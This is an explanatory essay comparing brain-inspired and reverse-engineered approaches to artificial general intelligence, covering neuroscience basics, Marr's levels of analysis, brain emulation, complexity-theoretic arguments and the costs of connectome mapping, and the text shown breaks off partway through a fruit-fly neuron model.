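# Brain-inspired and reverse-engineered routes to artificial general intelligence, and what they mean for machine ethics

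## The two ways of building from the brain, and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and carry out most of the mental tasks a person can. The human brain can already do this, so some researchers look to it for a design in one of two ways. In brain-inspired design, engineers borrow principles from neuroscience or psychology without reproducing any particular brain mechanism in full. In reverse engineering, researchers start from measurements of a working brain or mind and infer a model of how it works. Most current AI takes neither route, since its builders pay little attention to brains. The choice of route also matters for machine ethics, the study and construction of machines that take moral considerations into account. A machine's morality has to come from some account of human morality, and models of the brain and mind offer one.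 A machine built closely enough on a brain might also have interests that matter for their own sake.

### Neurons and the networks named after them

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives chemical signals on branching arms (dendrites), and when they excite it enough, it fires a short electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre (the axon). The far end of the axon releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that excite or inhibit the next cells at junctions called synapses. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but estimates of its synapses vary. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives around 600 trillion and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives 100 trillion, so any argument based on the number of connections is shaky. Some neurotransmitters, called neuromodulators, act more slowly and spread more widely, changing how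 whole regions behave over seconds to minutes.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers preserve a brain after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections under a microscope and trace each cell from section to section. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, point out that the usual electron microscope images contain very little chemical information. The images show that two neurons connect, but not which neurotransmitter passes between them or which receptors bind it, and those details help determine how strong a synapse is.

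Plasticity is the set of changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that neural pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Some changes briefly alter a synapse's strength, while others grow or prune whole connections. A connectome records the result of these changes at one moment, so a model built from that map alone has wiring but no way to learn.

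An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The weights correspond roughly to the strengths of synapses. Networks that recognise images also draw on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that early neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond to lines and later ones to more complex shapes. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, add that reinforcement learning, in which reward drives learning, resembles how the brain's dopamine system works.

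The resemblance is limited. Quanta Magazine reports that a deep network needs between five and eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. Standard networks have nothing that corresponds to neuromodulators, and in most models information runs only forward, whereas the cortex is full of feedback loops. Plasticity may be the difference that matters most for general intelligence. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and act. As Fellous and colleagues note, its weights change during training and then stay fixed while people use it, whereas a brain keeps learning throughout life.

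Neural networks and their old rival, symbolic AI, both grew out of the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the neuron as a logic device, either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could calculate with true and false statements. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 built on the idea of a network, changing the weights on its connections according to whether its predictions were right. Symbolic AI drew on the logic, and its programmers wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed in a 2018 essay, *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, that the AI of the 1950s was modeled on the layers of thought people are conscious of, such as logical reasoning. Symbolic AI was more successful for decades because computers were too weak for larger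 networks and funding was short. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues showed how to train deeper networks with backpropagation, a way of working out how much each weight contributed to an error, which did not come directly from neuroscience. Faster parallel computing made larger networks practical in the 2010s. In 2013 DeepMind's Atari-playing system still borrowed from the way the brain rehearses past experience, but by about 2020, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, many in the field had accepted Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that simple general-purpose methods win out as computing power grows.

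### What people mean by "brain-inspired"

DiCarlo's essay offers a useful way to sort projects. Reverse engineering works backwards from measurements of the functioning system, while what he calls forward engineering ignores the brain. He argues that many algorithms might explain any one layer of intelligence, and that brain measurements narrow the search. In his example, vision, researchers built layered networks whose units responded to images somewhat as recorded neurons do, and trained them on tasks people are good at, such as recognising objects from many angles. In 2012, with enough computing power and millions of images, these networks suddenly rivalled people in several domains.

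DiCarlo's example seems to be a better example of brain-inspired design than of reverse engineering. The 2012 networks kept the brain's layers but left out its spikes, feedback and chemistry, and their training method owed little to biology. Advocates of either route can claim the same success, so it helps to ask what someone measured in the brain and how much of that was built into the machine.

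Writers use these labels differently, so the labels alone don't show which approach is meant. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, uses "brain-inspired" to mean copying or reinventing the brain's high-level data structures and algorithms. Most people would call the copying reverse engineering. The Quanta Magazine article uses "brain-inspired computing" as another name for neuromorphic computing, a term often used for chips that work like nervous tissue. Byrnes sees no sign that such chips will matter for AGI.

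In a later series of posts, Byrnes switched to the term "brain-like AGI". *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* defines it as code with algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's, able to do the intelligent things people do "for the same underlying reasons". The definition applies whether programmers found those ingredients by studying brains or independently. So "brain-like", in his sense, describes the finished product, while "reverse-engineered" describes how someone arrived at it, and a system can be either without being the other. He also doesn't expect builders to copy the whole brain. Some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold down jobs, which suggests a builder could leave it out.

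### Marr's levels, and one bad meal

A project can copy the brain at different levels. David Marr, who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that a full explanation of any system that processes information has to cover what problem the system solves and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. Researchers call these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. We can illustrate all three with a familiar case, in which someone tries an unfamiliar dish, falls ill a few hours later and can't face the dish again.

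Signals from the gut arrive long after a meal, and the brain has to link them to the right food, ideally the first time, because eating a poison again could be fatal. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that Marr's computational level must explain why a computation suits the animal's environment. In this case, a new food is a more likely cause of illness than one eaten many times without harm. Mice learn in line with this. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and made them ill half an hour later with an injection of lithium chloride. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while those that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

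More than one procedure could produce this behaviour. The neurons that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness comes, the illness might reactivate them, or it might activate different neurons that join the memory later. To find out which, Zimmerman and colleagues followed the same neurons through the drinking, the illness and the later test. The flavour neurons fell quiet once the mice stopped drinking and became active again when the illness signal arrived. Those that the signal reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour at the later test. In outline, the brain reactivates its representation of the recent new flavour when harm arrives, and strengthens it.

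The parts include a group of cells in the hindbrain, the CGRP neurons, which carry the illness signal to the central amygdala, a region deep in the brain where 34 per cent of neurons responded to the new flavour and 11 per cent to water. When the experimenters stimulated the CGRP neurons half an hour after the mice drank, the mice developed the aversion without lithium chloride. The team also suggests that the brain might tell which flavour to recall through an enzyme in the amygdala, which becomes much more active after a new flavour and hardly changes after a familiar one. However, *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that silencing CGRP neurons only while the animals were drinking also prevented the aversion, for reasons the researchers could not identify. This result changes the account of the parts and perhaps of the procedure, but not of the problem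 the brain has to solve.

An engineer could copy this ability at any of these depths. A programmer who knew only the problem could write a few lines of code that keep a list of recent foods and identify the unfamiliar one as the cause. Someone who copied the procedure would build the recall step into a learning system, where it might help with any kind of delayed feedback. Copying the parts would mean modelling the cells. Bechtel and Shagrir give a reason to think copying the procedure can work in a computer: some patterns of organisation produce the same result across a wide range of implementations.

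### Working back from behaviour, or from tissue

The levels a reverse engineer can reach depend on what is measured. One kind of reverse engineering recovers cognition from behaviour: what people choose, how quickly, and what mistakes they make. Rational analysis, for example, tries to show that a behaviour is the best response to the demands of the environment given limited resources (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Researchers who build probabilistic models of thought in this spirit often make no claim about how the mind does the calculation. In the mouse experiment, they would need only the data from the drinking bottles.

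The other kind recovers neural function from tissue, through recordings, stimulation and connectomes. This allowed Zimmerman and colleagues to choose between procedures that would all have produced the same behavior, leaving the same bottles untouched. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often fail to determine a model's parameters, so experimenters also need to switch neurons on and off and observe the effects.

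People disagree about how much a builder of AGI can learn from behaviour alone. A reader of *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* suggested to Byrnes that psychological experiments could reveal much of how the mind works with little neuroscience, and asked whether he meant "mind-inspired" AGI. Byrnes replied that he had seen no compelling case of anyone getting from psychology to algorithms without considering how the brain is built, and the reader offered some candidates. Byrnes argues that behaviour mixes the brain's learning algorithms with what they have learned and with innate reactions. A builder of AGI mostly wants the learning algorithms, but experiments on adults mainly measure what has been learned, and experiments on infants mainly measure what is innate. This seems a fair objection to using psychology alone, but it applies much less when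 psychology is combined with brain recordings.

### Simulation and emulation

Two models can produce the same outputs through different internal processes. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs from the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever goes on inside the model. They call it an emulation if it matches those outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes at a stated level of biological detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain, by which they mean at least 90 per cent of its neurons.

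They take the distinction from the roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which also gives it in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes with its input I, and let its output O depend on that state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules F and G simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition of emulation is too demanding for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

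Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The language model falls short because a diary holds far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the writer's brain.

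The example is a persuasive objection to copying a particular person. It is a weaker objection to a project aimed only at general intelligence, which does not require any particular person's childhood memories. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap accordingly distinguishes an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity from one that also keeps most of an individual's memories and skills.

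Emulation differs from other kinds of reverse engineering in how much its builders must understand. Sandberg and Bostrom say builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but could in principle succeed without learning how the whole produces intelligence. In practice, they concede, builders would need some understanding to know which data matter and to test the result. Zanichelli and colleagues measure a model's faithfulness to the original separately from whether it qualifies as an emulation, so an emulation can still be a poor one.

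### What a judge of such a project has to decide

Anyone evaluating one of these projects or choosing between the routes has to answer the following questions, and earlier answers limit later ones.

1. Is the brain the right place to start, and if so, at which of Marr's levels?
2. If the plan depends on a map of a nervous system, can anyone make that map, and does it behave like the animal once it runs?
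3. Which theory of cognition is definite enough to program?
4. Does the part taken from the brain do any of the work, or would the system perform as well without it?
5. How do its cost, speed and results compare with those of AI built without the brain?
6. If the machine is to take its ethics from people, should it follow an account of how they judge or an account of which judgements are right?
7. Can models of human moral thinking give a machine moral judgement that holds up in new cases?
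8. Does it also need something like the social drives behind human morality, such as pleasure in approval?
9. Could the machine itself be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake?

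## Deciding whether to start from the brain, and at what level

Some of the usual arguments for starting from the brain only support studying it, while others support copying it at a particular level.

### Arguments for starting from the brain

The simplest argument treats the brain as an existence proof:

1. The human brain has general intelligence, and we know of nothing else that does.
2. A design that already works is a safer starting point than one that might not.
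3. So a builder of AGI should start from the brain.

The brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that its design is the only one or the easiest, or that people can work it out. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The claim that nothing else comes close to the brain has also weakened. DiCarlo's 2018 essay, which the MIT School of Science reprinted from *Wired*, listed using language and writing poetry among the things no artificial system could do, but language models now do both.

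A related argument appeals to evolution:

1. Natural selection has tested nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years.
2. Repeating a search on that scale would cost far too much.
3. So a builder should begin with what the search found.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador distinguishes an outer loop of evolution, which shapes the brain an animal starts life with, from an inner loop of learning within one lifetime. He thinks the outer loop accounts for most of what animals can do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows even when foster mothers of the other species raise them.

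However, natural selection favors intelligence only where it helps animals reproduce. Much of what evolution produced may be useful only to a particular animal in a particular place. Zador also accepts that an artificial version of this evolutionary search could run much faster than the natural one, so repeating it may be feasible.

His best-known argument concerns the size of the genome:

1. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which gives at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
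2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so picking out the target of one synapse takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
3. The list is therefore about 600,000 times too long for the genome.
4. So the genome must encode rules for wiring a brain, and those rules must be far more compact than the wiring.

Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly larger than his own figures give, but any plausible count of synapses leads to the same conclusion. That conclusion does not apply to very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and listing its connections by the same method takes under 60,000 bits, which its genome could easily hold.

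This is a good argument that a complete wiring diagram contains far more than a builder needs. It is weaker evidence that the rules are simple, since a gigabyte is a lot of code, and the code only works inside a growing embryo that can carry it out. We can also know that a short recipe exists without knowing how to find it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, restate the problem in terms of artificial networks to study it quantitatively. But according to *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), nobody had yet reproduced evolution's ability to innovate well enough to discover powerful network designs systematically.

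### Aircraft, accidents and details

The standard objection to copying the brain is that aircraft don't copy birds:

1. Aircraft fly without feathers or flapping.
2. Intelligence, like flight, may be achievable by quite different mechanisms.
3. So a builder of AGI has no need to copy the brain.

Zador replies that a plane can't dive into the water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine structured much like a brain could match it. This reply is reasonable if the machine has to match people at everything, but less so if it only has to do most mental tasks well. Events since 2019 also count against it. Zador wrote then that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and proposed the intelligence of a mouse as the next goal. AI systems have since become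 fluent in language and good at hard mathematics without anyone first building a machine with the intelligence of a mouse.

The analogy shows only that copying is unnecessary. Copying could still help, because birds and aircraft obey the same aerodynamics and a designer could learn some of it from either.

A more specific worry is that many features of the brain may exist because brains had to be made of cells and could evolve only by modifying what earlier animals already had. Recordings don't show which features these are, so a builder who copies what neuroscientists observe could copy some of biology's limits along with its principles. Byrnes suggests that spiking neurons might be an example. Evolution had no alternative to them, and they may be poorly suited to the brain's algorithms.

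Some borrowed features have turned out to be principles, though. Convolutional networks, the image-recognition networks that borrow from the visual cortex, apply the same small pattern of connections across a whole image. Zador notes that this works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in view. Engineers can therefore justify the feature without mentioning the brain. In general, telling principles from accidents requires finding out what each feature does, and it isn't obvious that neuroscience has the methods to do that.

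### Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's video game console used a nearly identical version. An earlier team had photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting map was detailed enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor and disable any of them. They ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play and had no controls, so the chip only started each game up.

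The pair knew what a correct explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the right unit, such as an adder, and stores the result. An adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They wanted to know whether any of the methods would lead towards this explanation.

In the first analysis, an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor in one region of the chip, including a group that stores information and another that mostly inverts signals. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how it processes instructions.

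Jonas and Kording next tested the effect of lesions, the equivalent of studying brain damage. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. Those 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need at that point and the others did not, but a neuroscientist might conclude that they include some "Donkey Kong transistors".

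The recordings looked surprisingly like recordings from a brain. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and found some transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none of the five they show has a direct role in setting that brightness. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet the chip as a whole was strongly coordinated, as neural tissue often is. Activity averaged over a region also showed rhythms, which researchers might take as clues to how regions communicate if they saw them in a brain, but which are by-products in the chip.

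Two methods came closer. One, Granger causality, tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The other method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but nobody could have worked out the cycle of fetching and executing instructions from them.

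Jonas and Kording raise several obvious objections to the comparison. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution produced the brain, while a small team designed the chip. They answer that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it is small and deterministic and they had complete data. This seems right for most of the differences, but one favours the brain. Much of what a brain has learned is stored in its wiring, whereas a game is stored mainly as a program in memory. The same transistors will run any program, so there was never much reason to expect a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong.

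Jonas and Kording also tested the methods without much theory to guide them. They say that tasks isolating a single computation would have made the lesions more informative, and that someone who already knew chips contain adders could have looked for one. The mouse study of food aversion worked more like this, since its researchers wanted to choose between three candidate procedures. So the chip experiment is strong evidence against the idea that enough data alone will explain the brain, but much weaker evidence against neuroscience that starts with competing hypotheses.

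### Copying the parts or working out the process

The team that mapped the chip copied it well enough to run its games without the later analysis. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works towards whole brain emulation, similarly argues that inferring a brain's high-level processes from behaviour is harder than copying its low-level parts.

Behaviour alone probably won't settle the matter, because many algorithms, each with many possible physical forms, can fit the same observations. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate this with sorting, since a sorted list looks the same whichever method produced it. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) summarises proofs by Patricia Rich and colleagues that inferring a cognitive function or algorithm from data can be intractable even when the data are complete and error-free. If the explanation can be any length,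 some versions of the problem have no general solution. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggests that similar barriers may help explain why neuroscientists have found so few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour.

However, copying parts is easy only when someone already knows what each part does. The chip had one kind of transistor, with three terminals and well-understood behaviour, whereas the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron and a similar variety of proteins at each synapse. Koene's comparison also leaves out researchers who combine behaviour with recordings and interventions. They have much more evidence than behaviour alone provides, but even full access doesn't guarantee success. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) argues that basic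 searches for circuits are hard even in artificial networks that researchers can observe and alter completely.

Byrnes takes nearly the opposite view to Koene. He expects building brain-inspired AGI to be much easier than understanding the brain, for roughly these reasons:

1. If a brain circuit does something useful, it does so by exploiting some regularity in the world, and people can understand that regularity and write code that exploits it too.
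2. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is a fairly uniform machine for learning, predicting and choosing actions.
3. A learning algorithm is much simpler than everything it goes on to learn.
4. So a builder can understand and write the algorithm without explaining the adult brain that results from it.

His favourite example is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach of a crab or lobster. Researchers have struggled for decades to understand how it works, but it produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Artificial networks also support the idea that learning algorithms are simpler than what they learn, because their training procedures fit in a textbook while the trained networks remain hard to interpret.

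Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he locates instincts. Evolution would keep an instinct that helped in 500 situations and did harm in 499, even if there were no tidy explanation for it. For the same reason, he thinks it could be harder to fully explain a tiny worm's nervous system, including every behaviour that helps it survive, than to find the principles of human intelligence. He admits that his optimism rests partly on a gut feeling, and that many better-informed people expect the work to take centuries.

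I would question the step from a useful circuit to an understanding of what it is for. A rhythm is easy to recognise from outside, but the chip experiment shows that people can record everything and still miss an adder if they don't know to look for one. Zador's evidence on instinct raises another problem for the argument. If the genome supplies a great deal of specific structure, a simple learner without it may learn slowly or learn the wrong things. We can't tell from the genome's size whether it encodes a general learner, a large set of instincts or some of both, because a compact set of rules could describe any of these.

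The objection that Byrnes's approach is "mind-inspired" rather than brain-inspired is partly about labels. The finished machine might contain nothing recognisably neural, but its designers would still have used evidence from the brain to choose between procedures. There is little reason to call a project brain-inspired if it could have reached the same algorithm from psychology alone.

### Whether learning from human data can work at all

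Engineers who train a machine to imitate people are also inferring a mind from behaviour, and van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. As the input grows, an intractable problem soon requires more steps than any computer could perform.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of situations *s* and human behaviours *b*, drawn from a distribution *D*. Call the set of all possible behaviours *B*, and the set of those a person might show in situation *s* *B*ₛ. The engineer must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

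Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random guess would look human, and ε(*n*) is a margin above it. The margin can be small as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition. These requirements are very weak, which is meant to make the result stronger.

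The proof compares this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of binary digits and *y* is a single digit. Either some short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to say which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that no fast method can do this in general, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science. The argument then runs by contradiction:

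1. Suppose a fast learning method can do Dr. Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh pairs, repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method can't exist.

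If the theorem applied to human behaviour, nobody could promise that training on human data would produce AGI, and systems that seem human would go wrong in a vast number of untested situations. Van Rooij and colleagues add that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception would not help, because a fast way to build and combine them would also solve the whole problem quickly.

Even so, the theorem would be too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that remaking a human-like mind is intractable. Dr. Ingenia receives samples of behaviour but no brain measurements, so the formal problem doesn't cover brain emulation. The problem also requires a machine to behave as people do, but a machine can be very capable without doing so, like a chess program that plays moves no person would think of.

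The proof also has a gap at the point where the learner receives the Perfect-vs-Chance data, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof assumes a learner that only has to work on human behaviour, but gives it data from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is much more structured than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. If the definition is changed to require a learner that can handle every such distribution, the proof works, but it then shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

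Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from light ones.

Guerzhoy also considers how someone might repair the proof. People can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones whose outputs look random, so perhaps some human behaviour is unlearnable. But if the data include the written working, the task may become easy. If they leave it out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting the messages of someone who uses a secret code. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not that it is learnable. I think he is right that the proof has a gap. The proofs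 by Rich and colleagues call for similar caution, because they concern the hardest cases and may not describe human minds.

*10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory sets no practical bounds on AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic and fully general solutions. The theorem allows for randomised methods, so only the objection about generality applies to it, and Guerzhoy makes that objection more precisely.

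His reply also suggests a reason to study the brain. Learning succeeds when the learner's built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, suit the data, as those of convolutional networks suit images. If human-like cognition can be learned only with the right assumptions, the brain is an obvious place to look for them, and Zador's wiring rules are one form they might take.

### Choosing a level

For general intelligence, the procedure looks like the best level, because it leaves out most biological detail and brain measurements can help to choose between candidate procedures. A builder who wants to preserve a particular person has to work at a lower level. Others select individual features of neural tissue. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), for example, recommend plasticity, sparse spikes and the linking of different senses as design principles for AGI. Such a list is easy to act on, but each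 item needs its own evidence that it is a principle rather than a biological detail.

| What to copy | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The problem the brain solves | A precise account of the task and the environment | Many procedures fit, and the problem as stated may be intractable |
| The procedure, especially the learning algorithm (Byrnes) | Rival hypotheses, and recordings and interventions that can separate them | Researchers pick the wrong procedure, or leave out instincts that it depends on |
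| The rules that wire the brain (Zador) | Knowledge of how brains develop, or an artificial search for similar rules | The rules don't work outside an embryo, or the search costs too much |
| Selected features of neural tissue (Shankar and colleagues) | A reason to think each feature helps, and hardware or training methods that support it | The feature is an accident of biology and adds nothing |
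| The whole brain, part by part (Koene) | A complete map, the behaviour of every kind of part, and the rules by which parts change | Missing measurements leave a model that runs but doesn't behave like the original, and nobody understands it well enough to repair it |

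## Mapping a nervous system and making the map run

To copy a brain part by part, researchers need a complete map of it and equations that calculate neural activity from the map. They now have complete maps for a worm and the fruit fly, and in 2026 several teams connected models of fly or worm neurons to simulated fly bodies. The results look lifelike, but how much they prove depends on which parts came from the animal and which a team trained or guessed.

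### From a living animal to a map

Researchers have to record a brain's activity before preserving it, because a preserved brain has no activity left to measure. In calcium imaging, they give neurons a protein that glows when the cells are active, and film them through a microscope. This can cover about a million neurons at once in a mouse's cortex, but usually at 1 to 30 images per second, which is too slow to detect many individual spikes. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but typically record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond to a cell's voltage, might eventually combine these strengths. Researchers have used it to record tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish for short periods.

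Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. In the mouse, recordings of a million neurons cover only about 1 per cent of the brain. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators. Most large recordings also last minutes or hours and are made with the animal's head fixed, so they miss much of its normal behaviour.

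After the animal dies, researchers slice and photograph its brain. Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the maps so far. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can also label particular proteins, which captures some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. This method has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace densely packed neurons in mouse cortex. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker pieces, which reduces the slicing, but they have resolved individual synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

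Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading takes a lot of work. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord that an international consortium published in September 2026. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

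Mapping a nervous system costs far less per neuron than it used to. The first worm map, which White and colleagues finished in 1986, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for 300 neurons. It took 15 years, partly because the team had to trace the cells on printed images with coloured pens. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, and a short summary of the emulation report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030.

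### The arithmetic from mouse to human

Suppose a microscope records one value for every cube of tissue 10 nanometres wide. A millimetre is 100,000 times as long as that, so a cubic millimetre contains (10⁵)³ = 10¹⁵ cubes. At two bytes per cube, it fills 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 2 petabytes. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.4 million, which gives

mouse: 500 × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte

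human: 1.4 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.8 zettabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data would take up 1 exabyte for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a human brain. The best compression methods they mention shrink the data by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the mouse data to about 8 petabytes and the human data to about 22 exabytes.

We can extend the fly's labour and the fish's cost per neuron in the same way.

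| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Uncompressed images | 1 exabyte | 2.8 zettabytes |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Proofreading at the male fly's rate | 18,000 years of labour | 23 million years of labour |

These costs are probably too low for mammals at any given level of technology. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each neuron requires imaging about 20 times as much tissue. Mammalian neurons also have more complicated shapes, which makes them harder to trace. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. In a human sample of about the same size, people have fully proofread only 104 of roughly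 16,000 neurons.

Better software could reduce the proofreading, and researchers can take as long as they need to map preserved tissue. Recording neural activity is harder, because physical limits may prevent anyone from tracking every neuron in a living mammal's brain. Emulating a mammal will probably require inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

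### What one model neuron does

A connectome leaves the strength and speed of each synapse unknown. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most connectome models fill this gap with the same simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the whole cell as a single point. Inputs push its voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold.

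Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fruit fly:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

*g* → *g* + *w* whenever an input spike arrives

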